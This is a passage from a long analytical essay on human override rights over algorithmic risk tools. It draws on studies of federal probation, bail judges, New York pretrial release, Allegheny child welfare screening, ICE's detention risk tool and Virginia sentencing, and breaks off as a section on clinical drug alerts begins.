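|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | People decide; the tool helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy tool | The tool makes most or all decisions | People decide; the tool helps only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the tool, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, followed by experiments with the practitioners who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before deployment. Article 14 does not itself require them, although it requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively.

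The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology since 2018. The departments must first publish reports on the technology's proposed uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting.

This proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose a tool, who have far more control over its errors than a caseworker with 60 files. But a laboratory test may not show how reviewers will behave at the end of a busy shift, and an approval process can become as much a formality as a signature. Even with a well-tested tool, cases will arise that nobody foresaw, and someone still needs the power to deal with them.

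Some of Green's evidence is also narrower than his conclusion. In most of his examples of harmful overrides by judges, the judge detained someone the tool would have released. Like the RAND result, these examples support limiting overrides in one direction. He also cites a child welfare evaluation in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so he is claiming that oversight is unreliable, not that it never works.

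### Where the views part

Supporters of two-way rights assume that reviewers can recognise both kinds of error, while those who want fewer overrides doubt that reviewers can reliably recognise either. A one-way right can make sense if reviewers are better at spotting one kind of error or if one kind does much more harm.

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers will correct a system's errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that wrong advice affected their judgements. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. But participants in such experiments can rarely question the patient or telephone a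 witness. A reviewer who can obtain information the system lacks has a much better chance of correcting it, and a stronger claim to a right to override in both directions.

The views also differ on how often reviewers use the rights they have. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. If officers agree out of habit, letting them override in another direction will change little, and the police need to give them more time or training, or replace the tool. Sele and Chugunova's participants, by contrast, used their right often and made the predictions worse. An organisation should therefore measure how often reviewers override in each direction, and how often they are right, before it decides which rights to add or remove.

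The case for fewer overrides is easier to accept if someone can undo a mistake later. A company that wrongly rejects a refund can pay it the following week, so it may do better to let software decide and to handle complaints well. But Green warns that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on the person already harmed. Checking a sample of past decisions avoids that burden, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

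One-way rights are most attractive when only one of the two mistakes is permanent, as supporters of the dispatch rule argue. The case for two-way rights is stronger when both mistakes can be permanent, as in child welfare. A child left in a dangerous home may die, and a family may never recover from a needless removal. A caseworker who can correct the risk rating in only one direction will therefore have to leave some irreversible mistakes in place.

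## Are people's overrides more accurate in one direction? Courts, probation and child welfare

American probation officers, bail judges and child welfare workers can often change a tool's recommendation in either direction. Studies of their decisions show which way they usually change it and, in some cases, whether they were right. In these settings, escalating a case means supervising someone more closely, setting bail or detaining them, or investigating a family.

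### Probation officers nearly always raise the risk level

In the United States, probation officers supervise some people convicted of federal crimes, either instead of prison or after it. Officers use a tool called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to score each person on 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person at a low, low/moderate, moderate or high level of risk, which guides how closely the officer supervises them. Officers can raise or lower this level, but a supervisor must approve either change.

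Federal guidance provides "policy" overrides for people convicted of sex offences and for people who are persistently violent, severely mentally ill, or young with a long criminal record. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in detail.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the tool's risk rating for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of those overrides raised the rating. Some imbalance is unavoidable because officers can't lower a low rating, which the tool gave to about a third of people. But officers raised 16% of the low ratings and lowered only 33 of about 22,000 high ratings. When they overrode a moderate rating, which they could have changed either way, they raised it 98% of the time.

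| Kind of override | Share of everyone assessed | AUC of the tool's levels | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 10.6% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The last two columns show how well the levels predicted a new arrest within two years among people whose level was changed by an officer. The AUC is the chance that a person who was rearrested had a higher level than one who was not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The levels predicted new arrests less well after every kind of override.

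The fall was largest for sex offences because officers moved 93% of those people to the high level, so the level could no longer be used to tell most of them apart. Officers did this mostly because guidance at the time told them to start such people at the high level, investigate further, and then lower anyone who didn't belong there. The figures cover only first assessments, so they don't show how many people later moved down. Officers now have to finish the investigation before they assign a level.

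A more direct test is whether the people officers raised were riskier than others with the same rating from the tool. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, made this comparison for 58,524 people. Officers had overridden 9.4% of the ratings, 6.5% for policy reasons and 2.9% at their discretion. These two shares are not directly comparable with the later ones, because the researchers read the officers' reasons and moved many overrides labelled discretionary into the policy group. The table gives the share of people arrested within a year.

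| Level the tool gave | Officer left it alone | Officer raised it to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

People whom officers raised to the high level were no more likely to be arrested than people whose level officers had not changed. The same was true of smaller changes, which were more often discretionary. Police arrested 3.6% of the low-risk people whom officers moved up one level. Arrests for violence, which include sexual assault, followed a similar pattern, although the study doesn't report sexual offences separately.

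Closer supervision might have prevented crimes that the raised group would otherwise have committed. Low-risk people moved to the high level had 3.1 contacts a month involving their officer, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people. In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% whether they sorted people by their old levels or their new ones. But the overall rate would be the same either way, because both figures describe the same people. The explanation is still doubtful, because supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly at all three levels. Also, people whom the tool itself rated high had about as many contacts as the low-risk people moved to that level, and police arrested 32% of them.

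Officers' rare reductions look much more accurate. In the 2016 study, the 20 people whom officers moved from moderate to low/moderate had an arrest rate of 10.0%, close to that of their new level, but that is only two arrests. In the 2020 data, officers lowered 175 people to the low level, and police arrested 9.7% of them over two years. The rate was 20.6% among people whom the tool had rated low/moderate and whose level officers changed at their discretion, nearly always upwards. Officers therefore seem to have chosen well when they lowered a rating, but they may have done so only in the clearest cases and might choose less well if they did it more often.

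The written reasons help explain why the upward changes added so little. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tool already measures, such as drug problems and criminal history, so officers counted the same facts twice. Other reasons had more to do with workload. Someone who wears a location monitor takes up more of an officer's time whether or not they are dangerous, so arrest rates cannot show that an override made for that reason was wrong.

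Staff sometimes lower ratings more often than they raise them. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study of 3,646 people in which staff lowered 144 ratings and raised 93. Those overrides also made predictions less accurate, so an organisation cannot assume that its staff are accurate in whichever direction they override less often.

### Most bail judges do worse than the algorithm

Probation is unusually easy to study because everyone stays in the community, so researchers can see who is arrested again. Bail is harder because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detaining the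 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new crime and releasing the rest, some with conditions such as regular check-ins.

Judges there worked shifts in a court that never closed, so the judge a defendant saw depended mainly on the time of arrest. Among people arrested at the same time and place, assignment was as good as random. Each judge therefore saw equally risky defendants on average, so differences in results come from the judges' choices.

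The comparison has three steps. First, the researchers take all defendants with scores below some cut-off and plot each judge's release rate for them against the misconduct rate of those released. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A line through these points, extended to a release rate of 100%, estimates how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below the cut-off had gone free. Second, they repeat this for many cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate. Third, they calculate for each judge *j*

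Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *M*ₛ₍*ⱼ*₎

Here *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and *M*ₛ₍*ⱼ*₎ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A positive Δ*ⱼ* means the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm. The comparison holds the release rate constant because a strict judge would otherwise look skilful just for detaining more people.

About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had decided. When the researchers relied less on extrapolation and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges, the share who did worse was still 87%.

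They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random choice. If the city had released everyone, about 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, but the rate among defendants whom judges actually released was 15.9%. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be close to half or nearly all.

These judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, the two kinds of override were about equally common, at roughly 10% and 9% of all cases. The method measures how well a judge ranks defendants overall, so it cannot show whether judges were worse at detaining people against the algorithm's advice or at releasing them against it.

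Two other findings suggest that some of the harsh overrides were mistakes. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Weaker judges were also less likely to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither is a strong predictor of risk.

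The stronger judges differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. They used the facts in the algorithm much as the others did, and they did not override it less often. In a survey, stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Stronger judges also relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment. Experience, sex, race and political party did not predict which judges were stronger, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

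In the same city, pretrial services officers could also recommend departing from the algorithm before the judge saw a case, if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, and nearly always recommended detention.

### New York judges add restrictions in felony cases

New York City's tool predicts whether a defendant will attend every court date. It can recommend release without bail or supervision (release on recognizance), recommend against it, or leave the choice open. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared this advice with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

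| Most serious charge | Judge followed advice to release | Judge followed advice against release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

In violent felony cases, judges added restrictions for 70% of the people the tool would have released (bail or detention for 41%, supervised release for 29%). They dropped restrictions for only 4% of the people the tool would not have released. In misdemeanour cases, by contrast, judges were more likely to loosen strict advice than to tighten lenient advice.

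The direction of an override may therefore reflect how much risk judges will accept for a given charge more than how well they predict. New York's tool requires a somewhat better score before it recommends release on a felony charge, but judges want a much better score than that. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the algorithm could recommend detention even for a misdemeanour. Judges there were more likely to reject advice to detain when the charge involved drugs or traffic, and less likely when it involved violence.

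Departures from the New York tool also produced a racial gap, although two-way override rights can close gaps between groups. The tool recommended release for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white people charged with violent felonies (77% or 78%). Of those it recommended, judges released 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. Controlling for factors such as charge type, criminal history and housing reduced the gap between white and Black defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. Like the probation officers, judges gave extra weight to past convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. The remaining gap could reflect bias, but the data did not include the exact charge, so other differences between cases may explain part of it.

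It is unclear whether the judges were right to add restrictions. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended and judges released, 92% attended every court date. But selective labels are a problem here too, and unlike the RAND study, this one doesn't compare outcomes between strict and lenient judges. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that some judges may never have looked at the tool's advice. Others may have agreed with its prediction but rejected its advice because they worried about public safety, although New York law requires them to consider only what will bring the person back to court.

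### Child welfare workers caught scores that were too low

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a rare case where the tool was wrong and the staff did not know it. Since August 2016, the county's child welfare hotline workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, so that someone investigates the family, or screen it out.

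Under the original rule, a worker could screen in a report with a low score without special permission, but needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a report that scored 18 or more for the risk of a court removing a child from home. The software labelled each of these high-scoring reports a "mandatory screen-in", but investigation was only the default, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff followed that default 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018.

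For some time after the launch, a fault made the software read parts of a family's record as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

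Staff overrode the mandatory label for 34% of the children whose reports carried it and screened in the rest. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. This shows some ability to spot a false alarm, but the other 57% of mistaken labels still led to an investigation.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 and the true score was higher, workers screened in nearly 60% of cases, compared with around 30% of other cases in the same range. Among children who should have had the mandatory label, the share screened in was about the same whatever score the worker saw. When a score was too high, workers' corrections were clear only at the top of the scale.

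The need for approval cannot explain this difference, because it applied only to the highest scores, where workers did correct scores that were too high. At lower scores, they could screen out overrated reports without approval but showed little sign of doing so. The difference more likely comes from the kind of error in the scores. Workers could still open the county's records and see a history that the score had missed, which would alert them to a score that was too low. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. A worker with less time, or one who had always relied on the score, might not have looked.

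Investigations supported many of the upward corrections. In the same 11 to 15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated children whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But their decision to open a case is also a human judgement, and they make it only for families whom workers screened in.

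The county has since made the defaults more even. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigation is now the default when the score is 18 to 20 and any child in the home is under 16. Screening out is the default when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors may override either default. In interviews cited in the same summary, some workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

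Investigating more high-scoring families did not clearly identify more families who needed help. The department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that workers screened in many more high-risk reports after these changes and the introduction of a new version of the tool. Yet the chance that an investigated child's family was accepted for services fell by eight percentage points. Other causes may explain at least part of this fall, since the rate also fell for more serious reports, which the tool does not sort.

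### Sales forecasters make better cuts than increases

Businesses can check both kinds of adjustment more easily, because they eventually learn how much they sold. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from supply-chain companies, where software predicts demand and planners then adjust the figure. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. The researchers attributed this to optimism.

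*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), an earlier article on more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies, found that planners had changed 75% of them. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm, perhaps because planners made them without specific news about the product. This gives some practical support to the theoretical rule He and colleagues derived, which forbids small upward moves but sometimes allows large ones.

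Planners and probation officers both did badly when they raised a number, but probably for different reasons. A planner may hope for high sales, while an officer may fear blame if someone she left at a low risk level commits a crime. In Allegheny, upward changes were better than downward ones, so raising a number is not inherently worse. In the good overrides in these studies, the person seems to have known something relevant that the tool had missed.

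### Close the overused direction, make it costlier or audit it?

Banning overrides in one direction is easiest to justify when those overrides carry no information. Federal officers' upward overrides come close to carrying none, at least for predicting arrests. A rule keeping low-risk people at the low level would have given their officers more time for others, and the arrest rates give little reason to expect much more crime. A similar rule in Allegheny would have left children uninvestigated because a database had wrongly returned a zero. Any organisation that bans upward overrides needs another way to correct a score when its inputs are wrong.

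Banning overrides may also fail to change what officers do. Cohen and colleagues oppose a ban because officers might supervise low-risk people more closely anyway, or manipulate the scores to get the supervision level they want. The records would then contain fewer overrides but less accurate scores, which would make the problem harder to find.

Making overrides harder in one direction leaves room for exceptions, but the added difficulty has to deter the bad overrides. Federal officers needed a supervisor's approval to change a person's level in either direction, and almost all of their changes were still increases. A supervisor who fears the same bad publicity as the officer is unlikely to block an increase. In Allegheny, staff needed approval only to screen children out, and they still screened out about a third of those with the mandatory label. Requiring approval is therefore not always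 a strong barrier, and it doesn't reliably separate good overrides from bad ones.

A better rule would require a reason that the tool has not already counted. A probation officer could raise a rating because of a new threat to a former partner, but not because of old convictions already in the score. This rule would call into question more than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides. Officers might learn to describe an old reason as a new one, so someone would have to check a sample of the stated reasons against the files.

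An organisation's recommendations can also change the downside of a decision for the person making it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes how a judge may treat a recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it, for reasons separate from what it tells her about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that they reduced the downside of leniency for the judge. New York's figures for violent felonies show that such recommendations may not be enough to make judges lenient when the charge is serious.

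In most settings, an audit should come first. Where outcomes are visible, as in probation, an agency can repeat the 2016 comparison. Among people with the same original rating, it would check whether those whose ratings staff raised did worse than those whose ratings staff left unchanged, and whether those whose ratings staff lowered did better. It should report policy overrides separately from discretionary ones, because fixing a bad policy means rewriting it rather than retraining the officers who follow it.

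Courts that detain people cannot make this comparison directly. They can compare judges if cases are assigned almost at random, but Angelova and colleagues warn that estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable. A court could use such an audit to design training or to decide whether its judges as a group should override less, but not to fairly take the right to override away from a particular judge. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are the best argument for keeping that right, but the audit could not reliably identify them.

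## What happens when a tool can recommend only one outcome? Immigration detention and sentencing

Probation officers, bail judges and child welfare workers had tools that could recommend either the lenient or the strict outcome. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, did too until June 2017, when it removed release as a possible recommendation, although officers kept the right to release people. In this section, escalating a case means detaining someone or, in the sentencing examples, punishing them more severely.

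### How ICE removed two of the four outputs

After arresting someone it wants to deport, ICE decides whether to hold them while their case continues. The law requires it to detain some people regardless of risk, such as those with certain convictions. It may detain the others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them without one. To be released under the regulations, a person must satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend their hearings, so the rules already favoured detention in doubtful cases.

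ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationally in January 2013 to help decide whether to detain or release people. The tool combines database records with interview answers, and rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It could originally recommend release, detention with the option of bond, or detention without bond, or refer the case to a supervisor. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) explains that an officer records whether they agree with the recommendation and gives reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

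Some advocates hoped the tool would reduce detention. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained its scoring rules through a freedom of information lawsuit. Their paper, *Manipulating Risk*, found that ICE had repeatedly adjusted the rules to match its staff's decisions. During the launch, ICE told supervisors that they could override the tool based on existing local policy. It later changed the scores for some offences and the thresholds for each risk level so that supervisors would override the tool less often, which moved people from a low danger rating to a moderate one.

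Staff overrode low-risk recommendations more often than high-risk ones, so such adjustments made the tool stricter. Green wanted agencies to improve tools that people often override, but an agency that copies its staff's preferences into the software can lower the override rate without making any decision more accurate.

In February 2015, under President Obama, ICE changed the tool to fit new enforcement priorities. The date a person entered the country became the main measure of flight risk, and drug possession now led to a medium danger rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), prepared for a lawsuit against ICE, analysed 20,433 decisions from the agency's New York office. The tool recommended bond in 21% of cases up to 13 February 2015 and in none of the 11,185 cases after that.

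New York officers could still set bond, but they almost stopped doing so. They set it in 559 cases in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. The tool had previously suggested an amount as well, so officers who set bond now had to choose it themselves.

The tool last recommended release in New York on 5 June 2017, apart from three entries in 2019 that Hausman considers data errors. According to Defense One (2018), the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release option so that the tool would conform to an executive order on immigration enforcement. Vice quotes a statement that the tool could "still make recommendations on bond eligibility", but the New York records contain no such recommendation after early 2015, so detention and referral were the only outputs left once release was removed.

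### Releases fell by about half

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) estimates the effect of the sudden change in June 2017 using a regression discontinuity in time. This method looks for a jump in outcomes at the date of the change. People whose cases ICE decided just before that date should resemble those whose cases it decided just after, so a gradual shift in arrests would not produce a jump. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

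Officers rejected only slightly more detention recommendations once these included people for whom the tool would previously have recommended release. If they had judged each case on its facts, they would have rejected many more. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release, which offset some of the small increase in rejections.

Before the change, officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release well over half the time, but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. The release recommendations still mattered in the cases where officers followed them.

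The estimate combines the effect of removing the release recommendation with the effects of other changes made at the same time. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, so that it recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. If managers also gave staff new instructions that week, the estimate would include the effect of those instructions too. The data contained no demographic information, so Hausman could not determine whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. Because of the selective labels problem, a fall in releases also does not show how many of the extra detentions were mistakes.

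### How much was the software and how much the policy?

The Trump administration changed its enforcement policy before it changed the tool. After an executive order in January 2017, Homeland Security Secretary John Kelly told officers in February to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history. The February instructions should not by themselves have caused a sudden drop in June, but they do affect any simple comparison of the years before and after the software change.

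The New York records help separate the two. The table covers people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk. It splits 2017 at the date of the software change, by subtracting Hausman's totals for one period from his yearly figures.

| Period | People rated low on both risks | Tool recommended release | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 37% | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 71% | 35% |
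| 2015 | 124 | 64% | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 73% | 58% |
| January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 95% | 79% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 322 | 0% | 96% |

In early 2017 the tool recommended release for nearly all of these people, yet ICE detained most of them. The enforcement policy, or staff's expectations of it, had therefore raised detention before the software changed. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors' override rate for people who posed a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the new version of the tool stopped recommending release, which supervisors had been rejecting. Someone looking only at override rates might have thought the tool had become more accurate.

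The missing output cannot fully explain what happened afterwards either. Referrals fell overall, but in New York they became the usual result for people rated low on both risks. From January 2018 to September 2019, the tool referred 206 of these 233 people to a supervisor and recommended detention for only 27. ICE detained 225 of the 233 without bond, so supervisors chose detention for at least 198 people for whom the tool had not recommended it.

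New York was also stricter than the software required, releasing under 2% of people after the change, compared with around 5% in Hausman's event study. The event study is good evidence that the June changes reduced releases, but New York's near-total detention was probably due more to local policy.

Among everyone the New York office processed, the shift came even earlier. ICE detained 60% of them without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015 and 94% in 2016, before the new administration took office and before the tool lost the ability to recommend release. Hausman says in his declaration that the changes in the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in final decisions. The yearly totals fit that claim better for 2015 than for 2017. But the loss of the bond recommendation may explain only part of the 2015 increase, because the 2015 priorities also changed whom ICE arrested and the number of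 New York cases fell by half.

The number of low-risk people in detention depends on who is arrested as well as on these causes. Koulish and Evans report that, among people the New York office detained without bond, the share rated low on both risks rose from about 15% to more than 30% soon after Trump took office. They attribute the rise to both wider arrests and the changes to the tool. Wider arrests were probably the main cause at first, because the tool still recommended release for nearly all of these people until June.

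### What the New York court found

In February 2020, immigrants represented by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders sued ICE in *Velesaca*. They alleged that since mid-2017 ICE's New York office had kept virtually everyone it arrested in detention without bond, including people who were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. Federal law requires ICE to decide individually whether to detain each person it may release, and the plaintiffs said the office had stopped doing so.

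ICE denied that any such policy existed. A deputy director of the office said that officers considered each person's circumstances, and that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year were of people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. ICE's lawyers also argued that because staff had the right to override the tool, decisions remained "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel", which they called a hallmark of individual judgement.

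Judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction in *Velesaca v. Wolf* and explained his reasons in May 2020. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that a no-release policy existed, which is weaker than a final judgment that it did. ICE presented evidence that the tool now referred more cases to supervisors and that staff disagreed with it more often. This did not persuade him, because neither fact explained why detention had risen so steeply. ICE had also not claimed that arrests of people with criminal records suddenly became more common in 2017. The judge therefore looked at what happened to the people ICE arrested, which is also the way to tell real authority from formal authority. He rejected a separate claim that ICE was ignoring disabilities, for lack of evidence.

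The injunction stopped the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. But by that date the office was already detaining about four in five people rated low on both risks. ICE could have returned to its early 2017 practice and still detained most of them.

The two sides settled in March 2022, with ICE still disputing the allegations. Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that ICE agreed to train its officers, to share quarterly figures and not to adopt a blanket no-release policy. Officers also had to write the reasons for each initial decision on a worksheet, but the settlement did not require any particular outcome.

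Three years later the plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court with a motion alleging that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Newsday reports that Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE was violating the settlement. Between March 2022 and February 2025, ICE had released people in 0.8% of cases and set bond in 0.4%. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* explains that the judge ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring.

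The worksheet should have made the two choices more equal, since an officer now had to give reasons for detention as well as release. Releases still stayed very rare, so the extra writing that release used to require was probably not the main reason officers seldom chose it.

ICE then restricted the formal right itself. According to the Washington Examiner's *ICE revokes bond hearings for immigrants fighting deportation*, ICE directed in a memo of 8 July 2025 that people who had entered the country unlawfully stay in detention throughout their deportation proceedings unless an officer granted parole. In the memo, ICE (2026) also said it would stop giving them a notice of custody determination, the form ICE uses to tell detainees its decision about bond.

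Hundreds of federal judges have rejected this policy, according to a Politico report cited in a February letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026). It is unclear whether ICE still uses the risk tool. Even if the tool could recommend release again, that recommendation would have little effect for people covered by the memo while officers could grant only parole.

### Two tools in Virginia

ICE officers answer to supervisors, who can reverse their decisions. Judges in Virginia have more independence, and they were free to ignore the two sentencing tools that advised them. Each tool could push sentences in only one direction. The tool for nonviolent felonies could recommend diverting low-risk people from prison or jail but could not recommend a sentence harsher than the guidelines. The tool for sex offences could only raise the guideline range.

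The working paper version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac's study of the nonviolent tool, found that people with lower scores received shorter sentences and people with higher scores received longer ones. The two tools therefore did not simply make sentences more lenient in one group and harsher in the other. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) reports no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

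Smith Forensic (2019) quotes Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the tool lowered sentences for sex offences, even though it could only recommend raising the range.

One explanation is that a tool with a single recommendation still divides people into those who receive it and those who don't. Judges may have treated a score too high for diversion as a reason for a longer sentence, just as a visa officer may distrust an applicant whom software did not approve. In sex offense cases, judges who would otherwise have feared the defendant was dangerous may have been reassured when the tool did not raise the sentencing range. This would explain both results, but the averages alone are not enough to prove it.

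By Hausman's account of Stevenson and Doleac's study, judges rejected 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it. A recommendation against diversion was in effect a score too high to qualify. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the pattern of these departures suggests judges were also pursuing objectives not built into the tools. They also found that the nonviolent tool disadvantaged young people, probably because youth raises a risk score even where a judge might see it as a reason for mercy.

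Virginia's tools at least still separated low-risk from high-risk people. After June 2017, ICE's tool recommended detention for more than nine in ten people, so its recommendation gave an officer very little information about each person.

### Why a missing recommendation changes decisions

Suppose the tool recommends releasing someone with low ratings on both risks. An officer who agrees records her agreement, and if the person later disappears, she can point to the recommendation. If she wants to detain him instead, she has to explain why.

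Now suppose the tool recommends detention for the same person. An officer who wants to release him must write down her reasons and persuade a supervisor who can overrule her. If he then commits a crime, the file shows that she rejected the tool's recommendation and that her supervisor let her. She can detain him without explanation. The rules for overriding the tool are the same in both cases, but she must now justify release instead of detention.

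When the tool refers a case, the supervisor has no recommendation to contradict, but also none to cite if the decision turns out badly. Only a release can go visibly wrong, so a cautious supervisor has a reason to detain even when the tool is neutral. This fits what happened to the 206 people the tool referred in New York.

Albright's finding that lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient supports this account. Another possible explanation for the fall in releases is that officers relied on the release recommendation for information about risk. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the tool still rated people as low risk after it stopped recommending release, though changes to the flight-risk scores make it hard to rule out.

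Alternatively, staff may have seen the change as an order. An ICE officer whose software never recommends release can guess what her managers want, and supervisors who overruled more releases would have confirmed her guess. Fear of blame and obedience to managers would produce the same figures. To tell them apart, an agency would have to remove a recommendation while telling staff that its policy had not changed, but ICE did the reverse.

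Restoring the release recommendation or sharing responsibility for mistakes could lead to more releases if officers mainly fear blame, but neither would help much if they are following orders and those orders remain in place. New York's record in early 2017, when staff rejected most release recommendations, suggests that managers' wishes mattered a great deal there.

An agency can check for this problem without knowing how accurate its tool is. For each outcome the law allows, it can ask whether any combination of facts would lead the tool to recommend that outcome. ICE's tool would have failed this check for bond from February 2015 and for release from June 2017. If an outcome is missing, the agency could restore it, or show staff only the risk levels so that no decision counts as an override.

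Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. An order to release half as many people would have been easy to recognise and challenge. ICE achieved about the same result with a software update, and the press did not report the missing option until the following year.

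## Does a right that is costly to use still count? Clinical alerts

At ICE, it is hard to separate the effect of having to justify a release from the effect of managers' wishes. Hospitals provide a better test because researchers in some trials have randomly varied the effort it takes to override a software warning. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as a dangerous interaction. The doctor can usually go ahead, but the effort this takes ranges from nothing to a telephone call.

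Here, escalating an order means holding it back for safety, and a doctor who overrides an alert de-escalates. An alert that doctors can override creates a both-flag rule, because the order stops only if the software flags it and the doctor agrees. Doctors can always cancel their own orders, so the alert adds effort only when they want to let an order through.

### From a notice to a hard stop

| Design | What the doctor must do to go ahead |
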